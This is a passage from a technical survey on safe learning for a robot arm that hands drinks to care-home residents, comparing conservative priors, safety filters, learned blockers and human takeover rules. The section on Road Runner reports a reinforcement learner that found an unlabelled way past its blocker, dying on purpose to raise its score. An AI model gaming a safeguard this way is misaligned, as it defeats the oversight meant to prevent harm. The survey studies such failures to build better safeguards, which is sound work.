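*SPARR* (2026) removes the operator from this stage and has an assembly robot learn its residual policy by trial and error on the real machine. This saves human effort but causes more live mistakes. SPARR also adds successful attempts to its good examples if they were faster than the median demonstration. That makes sense for assembly, but it would train an arm carrying a full mug to move faster.

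None of these experiments involved handing anything to a person. Jiang and colleagues warn that a policy transferred directly from simulation usually moves unsafely on a real robot, so the first live attempts should happen with nobody in reach, or with safeguards that don't depend on the simulator being accurate.

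## Starting from cautious assumptions

The arm can treat every unfamiliar action as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise. This *conservative prior* doesn't depend on an accurate simulator, and it could prevent many mistakes that a carer would otherwise have to correct. Designers can build it into the learner's model of the world, the range of situations in which the arm may act, a filter that checks its actions, or its estimates of danger. Every version requires some knowledge in advance and makes the arm refuse some handovers that would have gone well.

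### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that starts with several world models, each weighted by its probability. Experience raises the weights of the models that predict well. At each step, the learner takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share *β* of the total. It then scores each plan by the lowest reward that any of those models predicts for it, and follows the plan with the highest score. With *β* = 0.95, the models it ignores have a combined probability below 5%.

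Such a learner would avoid anything new, so it can also defer to a supervisor. It draws one world model and one model of the supervisor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the supervisor would get if both were right. If that reward exceeds the learner's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the supervisor acts. The supervisor also acts whenever every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

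The main guarantee concerns events that have never happened. If *β* is close enough to 1, the learner will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has defined it or would recognize it at the time. The proof uses a "twin" of the true world model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No earlier observation can tell the two apart, so the twin never loses weight relative to the true model. Once *β* is high enough to include the twin, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, and the learner picks another plan or defers. For a given event,

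chance that the learner causes it first ≤ (1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the initial weight of the true model and *c* is the twin's weight as a fraction of *w*. Suppose *w* is one in a million and *c* is one in a hundred. To keep the chance below 1%, the learner may ignore no more than one part in 10 billion of the total weight. If the carer first operates the arm for long enough to raise the true model's weight to one half, it may ignore one part in 20,000. Demonstrations therefore reduce the pessimism that the guarantee requires.

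The theorem also covers harmless events. Serving tea in a blue mug for the first time is unprecedented, so a *β* high enough to prevent a scald may prevent that too until the carer has done it once. The protection ends with the first precedent. If a carer spills tea in someone's lap and rewards continue, the observations rule out the twin, and the guarantee no longer covers spills of that kind.

In the long run, the learner gets at least as much reward as the supervisor and almost never asks for help. It can even do better than the supervisor. If the supervisor tosses a coin between two actions and one yields twice the reward, the learner chooses the better one more than half the time. But the results don't include how long this takes, so the care home can't use them to estimate how many corrections the method would save in a month. They also depend on the assumption that the true world is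 on the list. A list broad enough to make that likely might contain every model that a computer program can express, and the learner would have to reweigh them all and compare every possible plan over an unlimited future. No computer can do that, and Cohen and Hutter say their method is tractable only for very simple lists.

### Declining to act without a supervisor

Liaw and Plaut remove the supervisor. Their learner already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each round it either runs the policy or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what would have happened otherwise. Running the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. Distance from a familiar central case measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and *L* again limits how fast the reward can change with distance.

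Caution is provably necessary. Suppose the reward is 1 − *L* × distance, and extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. A learner that acts in the first round without checking the distance then has an infinite expected loss from that action alone. Standard trial-and-error methods often start this way, by trying every option once.

Caution provably can't help when everything is unfamiliar. Suppose all the situations in *T* rounds lie at distance *T*. Acting either always earns 1 or always loses *LT* − 1, and abstaining doesn't reveal which. A learner that never acts misses a total reward of *T* in the first case, while a learner that acts even once loses at least *LT* − 1 in the second. Every strategy therefore risks a loss that grows in proportion to *T*.

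The algorithm draws a *trusted region* of radius ln *T* around the familiar case and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes. In each cube it runs the policy until the average reward is so low that neither chance nor variation within the cube could explain it, and from then on it abstains there. Inside the region, the learner keeps acting until it has evidence of harm, so it is not at all pessimistic there. The radius limits the damage. For a million rounds it is about 14, so with *L* = 1 one action can lose roughly 14 times the largest possible gain, which may be acceptable when the harm is tea spilled on a table but not when it is a burn.

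The guarantee is also weak over realistic periods. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the reward lost through exploring grows roughly as

*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1)

and the learner also misses whatever it could have earned outside the region. A learner that never acts loses at most *T*. Even with *n* = 1 and ignoring constants, the formula gives less than *T* only after about 24 million rounds, which is more than 300 years at 200 handovers a day. The designer must also know *L* and how noisy the rewards are, and the situations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution.

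### Expanding a set of safe settings

Liaw and Plaut suggest that evidence of safety in one cube could justify enlarging the trusted region around it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, similarly expands a safe set. It needs at least one safe setting to start from, as *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) explains.

Suppose a carer wants to know how fast the arm can carry a full mug, and measures safety by the smallest gap between the liquid and the rim. Tests at 10 cm/s show that the gap is at least 12 mm. If each extra centimetre per second reduces the gap by at most 4 mm, every speed up to 13 cm/s must be safe. A test at 13 cm/s might then show a gap of at least 8 mm, which extends the safe range to 15 cm/s. In general, a new setting joins the safe set if

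lowest plausible safety margin at a tested setting − *L* × distance to the new setting ≥ 0

SafeOpt next tests the setting whose result is most uncertain among those that could expand the safe set or be the best. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once and proves that the set keeps growing until it can grow no further at the chosen accuracy. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) avoids the need to know *L* by using a statistical model's confidence range, so safety depends on that model being right. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) deals with machines that move from state to state, and adds the requirement that the machine can reach each new state safely and get back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies the same requirement when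 the outcomes of actions are random.

These methods can miss good settings. If the tea sloshed over the rim at 20 cm/s but not at 30, the search would stop below 20 and never reach the safe setting at 30. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a search designed only to find the best setting may also stop expanding the safe set before the set contains the best safe setting. The paper's method therefore alternates between looking for the best setting and expanding the set.

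### Filtering each action

A *safety filter* lets the policy propose any action and changes only the dangerous ones. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

so *h* may fall quickly while it is large but must fall ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that does.

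For the drinks arm, let *h* be the distance between the mug and the user's hand minus 5 cm. If the hand is still and the arm approaches at speed *v*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. If the hand also moves towards the mug at speed *u*, it becomes *v* ≤ *αh* − *u*. With *α* = 2 per second, the limits are:

| Distance from mug to hand | *h* | Top speed if the hand is still | Top speed if the hand approaches at 30 cm/s |
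|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 40 cm | 80 cm/s | 50 cm/s |
| 15 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm/s | Retreat at 10 cm/s or more |
| 7 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm/s | Retreat at 26 cm/s or more |

At 15 cm from a still hand, the filter would cut a proposed speed of 50 cm/s to 20 cm/s but leave 10 cm/s unchanged. An arm that always moves at the limit approaches the 5 cm boundary without crossing it. But if the arm can retreat at no more than 20 cm/s, no action satisfies the condition in the last row, and the guarantee fails. It also fails if the camera places the hand farther away than it is. The mug has to reach the hand eventually, so the designer needs a different rule for the last 5 cm.

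The filter needs the person's position and motion. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, built a filter for wheeled robots that uses an ordinary colour camera. In simulation, a conventional filter with access to exact positions corrects the robot's actions around a moving person. A neural network then learns to reproduce those corrections from three camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed action. The conventional filter accounts only for people who appear in those frames, so the network isn't trained on corrections it couldn't predict. It also keeps an extra margin because people change speed. The network reduced collisions in real environments, but it only approximates the conventional filter and doesn't have its guarantee.

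A distance rule can't describe a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter to recognize spills from images. It combines a world model with a classifier that learns from labelled images which states are failures. The program then gives each state a safety score:

score = the lower of (safety margin now) and (best score that any action can reach next)

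The margin is negative once a failure has happened, so the score is negative if a failure has already happened or if no action can prevent one. In one simulated test, the score turned negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip. The classifier alone didn't detect the failure until step 28, when the blocks had fallen. If a proposed action would bring the score below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the safest action it can find.

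Nakamura and colleagues used 1,300 recordings for a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, and sweets spilled in 150 of them. They deliberately gave the arm a poor policy, copied from demonstrations with a sealed bag. With this policy, the filter reduced the share of attempts with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%, in 15 attempts per condition. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. With a good policy, the arm spilled one sweet in 15 attempts, with or without the filter.

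Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too cautious or too confident. When the training data for a simulated car contained no right turns, the filter classified every state that needed a right turn as unsafe. In an experiment with a bag of sweets, the filter failed to prevent spills when the researchers switched to stiffer bags from another brand.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address the overconfidence by treating uncertain predictions as failures. They train several copies of a predictor and count a prediction as uncertain when the copies disagree by more than a set threshold. Familiar movements rarely exceed this threshold, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter catches every unfamiliar danger. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, failures fell from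 30% with the earlier filter to 20%. The new filter overrode the policy about 38% of the time instead of 7%, and left 8% of attempts unfinished instead of 1%. A version that also treated ordinary randomness as a sign of danger reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

Filters for other tasks show similar trade-offs. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) applies a filter to robot arms whose policies take images and written instructions as input. *SAGE* (2026) combines a barrier filter with training for robots that carry loads with people. The table uses each paper's own definition of success, and the *SAGE* row shows results for the filter before any additional training.

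| Filter | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* | 65.6% of attempts | 27.3% | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| *SAGE*, filter only | 127.5 collision steps per 1,000 | 1.9 | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, simulated blocks | 36% of attempts | 20% | 64% | 80% |
| Seo and colleagues | 41% of attempts | 20% | 58% | 72% |

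A filter often raises success when a collision or fall would have ended the attempt, but it can lower success when the policy has not learned to work within the filter's limits. In *SAGE*, additional training with the filter in place brought success to 71.0%, reduced collisions further, and lowered the load-drop rate from 37.4% with the filter alone to 20.8%. A dropped load is itself a danger when an arm is carrying hot tea, so preventing collisions is not enough. *VLPSA* (2026), which filters a robot's whole-body motion and also protects objects the robot is holding, avoided collisions better in every case but made some tasks harder.

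A filter also has to guard against the right danger. *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator use an image to specify which outcome to avoid while the robot is in use. For example, a carer might show it a picture of a tilted mug.

### Learning pessimistic estimates from recordings

Another approach is to learn a cautious estimate of danger directly, without a world model. A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. Ordinary training can badly underestimate this probability for actions that the recordings don't contain. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to minimize

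prediction error + *k* × (average danger estimate for recorded actions − average danger estimate for actions the policy now proposes)

The second term raises the danger estimates for proposed actions and lowers them for recorded ones, so an unfamiliar action looks more dangerous than the evidence alone suggests. The learner draws actions from its policy until one has an estimate below a set threshold. If none of 100 draws does, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

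In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it, this reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But quite a few failures remained even with the permitted rate set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate at first. It took about 500 attempts for the average failure rate to drop below the chosen limit. At 200 handovers a day, the care home would reach 500 attempts in two and a half days, but people would be in the way of the early mistakes. The main comparisons used a limit of 3% per attempt, which would allow six failures a day in the care home.

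Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that if the limit becomes stricter over time, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. That guarantee is reasonable for bruises but not for catastrophes, because it still allows the total to grow without end.

Data collected before the live phase can prevent some of the early failures. Adding 1,000 moments labelled safe or unsafe substantially reduced failures in a simulated driving task. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains its critic in advance, then uses it to limit failures while the learner adapts to a new version of the task, such as walking faster. This training includes visits to unsafe states, so the drinks arm should do it away from users.

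How many mistakes the learner makes depends heavily on the quality of this preparation. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a separate safety policy before exploration starts. Across three runs, the learner made no mistakes with one such policy and more than 25 with the worst. In a simulated pole-balancing task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over. The switch came too late, probably because the policy had little training in those states.

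Pessimistic estimates are not always a good substitute for identifying failures. Seo and colleagues adapted two methods that use such estimates to their block-pulling task. One reduced the failure rate only from 41% to 33%. The other left it at 41% and also left 12% of attempts unfinished.

### Why a cautious learner stays timid

A robot arm that always holds on to a mug never learns when it could have let go, and a conservative prior causes the same problem. If the arm estimates that a new mug has a 30% chance of slipping, but may act only when the chance is below 10%, it never tries, so the estimate stays at 30% even if the mug is safe. More pessimism makes this worse. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if a critic overestimates danger too much, the learner may find no acceptable action and stop.

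The harm budget shows what the care home would gain and lose by using a filter. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of dangerous handovers before they start, but also 10% of safe ones. The carers still catch 95% of the dangerous handovers that get through, and one in ten of those they miss still causes an injury.

| In 30 days | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Live corrections | 114 | 11 |
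| Uncaught errors | 6 | 0.6 |
| Expected injuries | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Safe handovers refused | 0 | 588 |

The filter prevents nine-tenths of the corrections and injuries, but a carer has to serve 588 more drinks by hand. Without new information, the filter will block about as many safe handovers every month.

A carer can supply that information by reviewing each blocked handover and saying whether it would have been safe. That means 696 labels in 30 days, or about 23 a day, and 108 of them would identify dangerous actions. The arm therefore gets nearly as many examples of danger as it would without the filter, and the carer can give them while the mug is still on the table. The total amount of work increases, but much less of it is urgent. (The learner could also choose which cases to ask about, as in the methods with query guarantees, or the carer's decisions to block actions could train a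 classifier.)

The carer may be as cautious as the filter, in which case the labels would only confirm the filter's mistakes. The care home can check this by testing a random 5% of the blocked handovers with lukewarm water and a volunteer. That would be about 35 handovers a month, around five of them dangerous. The sample should be random because a cautious learner would choose the cases it rates as nearly safe and find out little about the rest.

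## Having a person block every dangerous action

A carer who reviews the arm's proposals and blocks the dangerous ones also produces examples from which a program could learn to do the blocking. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on three Atari games. The goal was for a learner to master each game without taking any catastrophic action, meaning one that the supervisor finds unacceptable even at the start of training.

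### Blocking, replacing and penalizing

The learner improves by trial and error. At every step it proposes an action, and the supervisor checks the proposal before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the supervisor substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of its normal reward. If the drinks arm proposed to let go of a mug too early, the supervisor would make it keep its grip, and the arm would receive the penalty.

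A program records each action the learner proposes and whether the supervisor blocked it. A neural network called the *blocker* then learns to predict these decisions, and stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold can start very low, so that the blocker also stops many harmless actions, and then rise until the learner can do the task. Once the blocker performs well on examples outside its training data, it permanently replaces the supervisor.

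The scheme grew out of *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In a world with few states, a program can keep a table of blocked actions, and the supervisor can leave once the learner has tried each dangerous action once. A robot that works from camera images needs a classifier that generalizes to new states.

Abel and colleagues also considered a supervisor whose estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most *β*. If the supervisor blocks every action that looks more than 2*β* worse than the best-looking one, the best action is never blocked, and no permitted action is more than 4*β* worse than the best. For a carer who can judge the chance of a safe handover to within two percentage points, this rule permits actions up to eight points riskier than necessary, which may be acceptable for cold water but not for hot tea.

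### Three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is truly irreversible, so Saunders and colleagues declared certain events to be catastrophes:

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Move up | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
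| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | The learner chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Two of the researchers acted as supervisors. They slowed the games down and watched every frame for about 4.5 hours. The blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, it died about once every 200 frames, and blocking reduced that to once every 10,000. Blocking didn't seem to hinder learning in any of the games.

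The Pong blocker also worked for learners it had not been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A builder who replaces the learner may therefore be able to keep the blocker, at least when the danger is as simple as crossing a line on a screen.

### Why penalties alone were not enough

Saunders and colleagues compared blocking dangerous actions with penalizing the learner for them but letting them go ahead. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in the rest of the game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The learner still kept causing them at a low rate that did not appear to be heading to zero.

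In Pong, the learner kept attempting catastrophes mainly because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. A learner that has avoided the forbidden zone for a long time has few recent penalties to learn from, so its policy drifts until it tries the zone again. To check this, the researchers counted a trained learner's attempts with the blocker still in place. It made 0.012 attempts per game while it was still learning, but only 0.003 when they switched learning off. Also removing the randomness from its choices brought the figure to zero, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not help. During continued training, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

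So the drinks arm could go a month without letting go too early, then make that mistake after its next update. Its blocker has to stay in place as long as the arm keeps learning. The follow-up study *Look Before You Leap* (2021) tries to reduce forgetting by storing safe and unsafe experience separately.

### How the learner got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and can score more points there than on the harder second level, so dying could raise the learner's score. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of exploiting this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. Deaths became almost as frequent as they were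 without oversight.

The researchers then looked through the blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A test on held-back examples can't reveal this kind of failure, because those examples come from the learner's earlier behaviour. As the learner changes, it reaches states that the supervisor never labelled. If dangerous actions also bring a reward, trial and error tends to lead the learner to the ones the blocker misses. For example, a drinks arm could have a bonus for speed and a blocker that recognizes an early release only when the hand comes from the front. The arm might then learn to release early when the hand comes from the side.

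Saunders and colleagues suggest having the supervisor do more rounds of labelling as the learner's behaviour changes. *Look Before You Leap* treats disagreement between several blockers as a sign that a case is unfamiliar. With either measure, the learner could still find a loophole that looks too familiar to be flagged.

### Why a safer learner takes longer to supervise

The labour that a blocker needs follows a simple formula:

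*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

The supervisor's total watching time is *C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*, where *t* is the time per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and *N* is the number of dangerous examples the blocker needs. In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was dangerous, and 120 dangerous examples were enough. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds (4.4 hours).

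That total was low because the learner was still bad at avoiding the zone. After 200,000 frames, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with a learner that attempted catastrophes this rarely, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of watching round the clock.

Preparing a learner with demonstrations, simulation and cautious filters before it goes live makes dangerous proposals rarer, so the supervisor has to watch for longer to collect the same number of them. At the care home's rate of one dangerous action in 50 handovers, collecting 120 examples takes 6,000 handovers, or 30 days. If better preparation cuts the rate to one in 1,000, it takes 600 days, and at one in 10,000 it takes more than 16 years. The harm per day falls in proportion to the rate of dangerous attempts, but carers still have to supervise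 the arm throughout.

A realistic blocker would also need far more than 120 examples, since a spill can happen in many more ways than a paddle can cross a line. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) notes that a good blocker can still require a lot of data. Some dangers also appear only after the learner has gotten far into the task. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a learner playing the game Montezuma's Revenge might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

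### Staging the danger

A supervisor can start the learner near a danger instead of waiting for the learner to reach it. Saunders and colleagues did this in Space Invaders. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, the learner stayed to the left of it and seldom went near the other two. The researchers estimated that labelling enough shots at all three barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the player in the centre or on the right.

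Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, staged failures on a real robot arm. An operator steered the arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to cause on its own, such as pushing a supposedly fragile object into a wall. Recording these failures took 10 to 20 minutes per task. Demonstrations of the task and of escapes from near-failures brought the total to 30 to 60 minutes. A world model learned from the recordings to predict failures a few steps ahead, and a separate recovery policy took over whenever the predicted risk was too high.

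The three tasks were pushing the fragile object, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball without letting it leave the field. Over 50 training attempts per task, the safeguard reduced failures that needed a person's help by an average of 73.1%. In simulation, the reduction was 43.6%, and the learner still failed 879 to 3,393 attempts over a million steps, depending on the task.

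Staging mostly solves the problem of rarity for dangers that someone can think of and easily reproduce. For example, a carer could record a hundred premature releases over an empty chair in an afternoon. But staging doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar failures, because nobody would have thought to stage something like the corner trick in Road Runner.

### Overseers that learn to intervene

Most of the recent work has a different aim from the 2017 work. In HIL-SERL, a widely used method for training real robots, a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble, mainly to speed up learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), for example, instructs operators to let the robot explore within fixed safety boundaries until time runs out when it first goes badly off course. Operators are to step in early only after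 the same error has happened twice in the same place.

Several methods from 2026 automate these takeovers. UniIntervene, by Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates

risk score = (1 − estimated value) × sum of recent shortfalls in progress

When the score stays high, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier attempt. On five real tasks, this cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised average success from 81% to 88%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main burden of human supervision comes from slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Their score detects a lack of progress, so it might not flag an arm that carries hot tea quickly and directly into someone's hand.

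*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) introduces AutoSERL, which uses geometric rules instead of human takeovers. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of a single demonstrated path, a program steers it back. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. On five of six tasks, the robot needed no more training time than with human takeovers. The demonstrated path avoids fixed obstacles, but the rules don't account for a person who steps into it.

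Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, let the overseer learn at the same time as the robot. A scheduler repeatedly chooses who controls the robot next: the learner's own policy, a program that steers back towards a successful demonstration, or a program that plans movements from the positions of the objects. The scheduler learns from experience which choice leads to success, and pays a small cost each time it calls for help. At intervals it also has to leave the learner unassisted for a while, since otherwise the helpers could hide how much the learner has improved. A person can override everything. Lin and colleagues compared four methods on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel:

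| Method | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.77% |

The robot still had help in 56% of its training steps, but programs supplied nearly all of that help. In a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

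The 0.77% counts only the time a person spent at the controls. On the ring task, a person steered for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training, but someone had to watch throughout, ready to take over. People took over mostly in the early stages, when the immature policy could enter unsafe states, so the programs handled the routine corrections and left the dangerous ones to the person. Deng and colleagues likewise say that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

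*Recova* (2026) turns the person's help into new recovery skills. An AI agent monitors the robot, tries a known recovery when something goes wrong, and relies on a human demonstration when no known recovery fits. On one task, the rate of human intervention fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds of data collection. This is good evidence about common failures, but rare failures may not have occurred in those four rounds.

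An agent can also write its own safeguards. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent drove a mobile robot into a cabinet and then added a check for free space before every turn. The check is sensible, but the agent added it only after a collision, so it doesn't meet the standard that Saunders and colleagues set.

### Catastrophes that nobody can stop at the last moment

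The 2017 experiments used only catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable*, meaning that a player can avert them just before they happen. In Pong, moving the paddle up at the last moment keeps it out of the forbidden zone, and the supervisor can see this without being skilled at the game. Losing a point is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the end no move can get the paddle to the ball.

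The drinks arm faces both kinds of danger. Releasing the mug too early is locally avoidable, because the arm can prevent it by holding on until its fingers open. A mug filled to the brim may spill near the user whatever the arm does once the mug is in the air, so the person needs to block the arm before it lifts the mug off the table.

Speed can turn an avoidable accident into an unavoidable one. Abel and colleagues point out that a slow car can brake just before an obstacle, whereas the supervisor of a fast one must recognize the danger well in advance. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculate the warning that a robot needs as

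required warning = reaction time + speed / braking deceleration + safety margin

An arm that moves at 50 cm/s and brakes at 2 m/s² takes 0.25 seconds to stop. Adding a reaction time of half a second and a margin of 0.2 seconds brings the total to 0.95 seconds, so the order to stop would have to come while the mug was still about 40 cm from the hand. At half the speed, 19 cm would be enough. Braking can also spill the tea, because a deceleration of 2 m/s² tilts the surface by about 12 degrees and raises it by 8 mm at the front of a mug 8 cm wide. Gentler braking spills less but requires an earlier order to stop.

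Farooq and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models that interpret images could give such warnings. They ran three small open models, with no special training, on recordings from robots moving indoors and through crowds. One configuration gave some warning before 84 of 86 unsafe events, but a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would have warned before all 86. The configuration with the best timing gave a usable warning for only 19 events. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11 and not at all for seven. No configuration recognized more than about 1% of the frames in which the danger had already arrived. Larger or specially trained models might do better, but these could not replace an attentive carer.

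Even a timely block helps only if the replacement action is safe. In Pong, the replacement action, "up", was always safe. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot begin a forbidden task and then handed control to policies trained not to do it. Some finished the task anyway, and others left it unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. The researchers then trained a policy to stop moving and keep its grip, using examples from every stage of the task. It completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of attempts, with no recorded drops or other physical incidents. They applied the method only to tasks where a test had shown that holding still was safe, so it doesn't cover cases such as a mug already tipping over someone's lap.

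People don't always supply a better action either. In the experiment with eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* (2026), the supervisor's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Automatic recovery can be unreliable too. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot's recovery policy worked only 70% to 91% of the time. Two methods that depended on it kept returning to unsafe states, and the robot fell tens of thousands of times during training. A blocker for the drinks arm should therefore step in while recovery is still reliable, even if the spill is several seconds away.

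## Deciding when the person takes over

A blocker replaces single actions, but sometimes the carer has to steer the arm for several seconds to return a tilted mug to a safe position. A *gate* is the rule that decides when control passes between the learner and the supervisor. With a *human gate*, the carer watches the arm and takes over when something looks wrong. With a *machine gate*, a program calls the carer when it estimates that the carer needs to take over.

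### When the person decides

Some versions of DAgger make a weighted random choice at every step between the person's action and the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this suits people badly. If a driver's steering works only some of the time, the car seems to lag and the driver may overcorrect. People also find it hard to label actions well when they have no control, because they steer by noticing how the machine responds.

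In HG-DAgger, the person takes over whenever they judge the situation unsafe, and keeps control until they hand it back. The learner trains only on the initial demonstrations and what the person does during these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over the first 5,000 samples recorded in test drives, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained to copy demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. There were only five test layouts, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be chance.

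Two people supervised the car. One took over to teach it, while a safety driver only watched for real danger. A care home could do the same, with one carer correcting the arm and another holding a stop button. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where the person can't quickly recognize and react to danger.

### When the machine calls for help

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, an early method in which the machine decides when the expert takes over. A second neural network predicts from the camera image whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. The threshold was 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, which flagged about a fifth of the initial examples.

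In a driving simulator, a policy trained only on demonstrations drove its test laps perfectly with this gate in place. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of training on the flagged moments, the policy drove perfectly without the expert. The expert was a program that could take over instantly. In another run, the gate learned to predict disagreement a second ahead, which is closer to what a human supervisor needs, and the results were similar.

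Disagreement with the carer is a crude measure of danger. An arm that is 2 cm off the carer's path does no harm above the table but can spill the tea at the user's fingers. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out in *EnsembleDAgger* that any single threshold on disagreement is therefore either too strict far from danger or too loose close to it.

Their gate also measures *doubt*, which is how much several trained copies of the policy disagree, similar to the safety filters that compare several predictors. Suppose five copies propose to move a familiar mug at 10, 11, 10, 9 and 10 cm/s. The standard deviation is 0.6 cm/s. For a new mug they propose 2, 18, 10, 25 and 5 cm/s, and the standard deviation is 8.5 cm/s. With a doubt threshold of 3 cm/s, the arm may not move the new mug. It may move the familiar one only if the average proposal is also close to the expert's action.

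In a simulated balancing task, the disagreement check alone let the learner act in scattered and often dangerous states, where it agreed with the expert by chance. The doubt check kept it near states it had trained on. In a simulated running task, the doubt check also produced better learners than the disagreement check for the same loss of performance during training.

Kelly and colleagues set the doubt threshold by recording the learner's doubt each time a person took over and averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started with doubt above this threshold as when it started with doubt below it.

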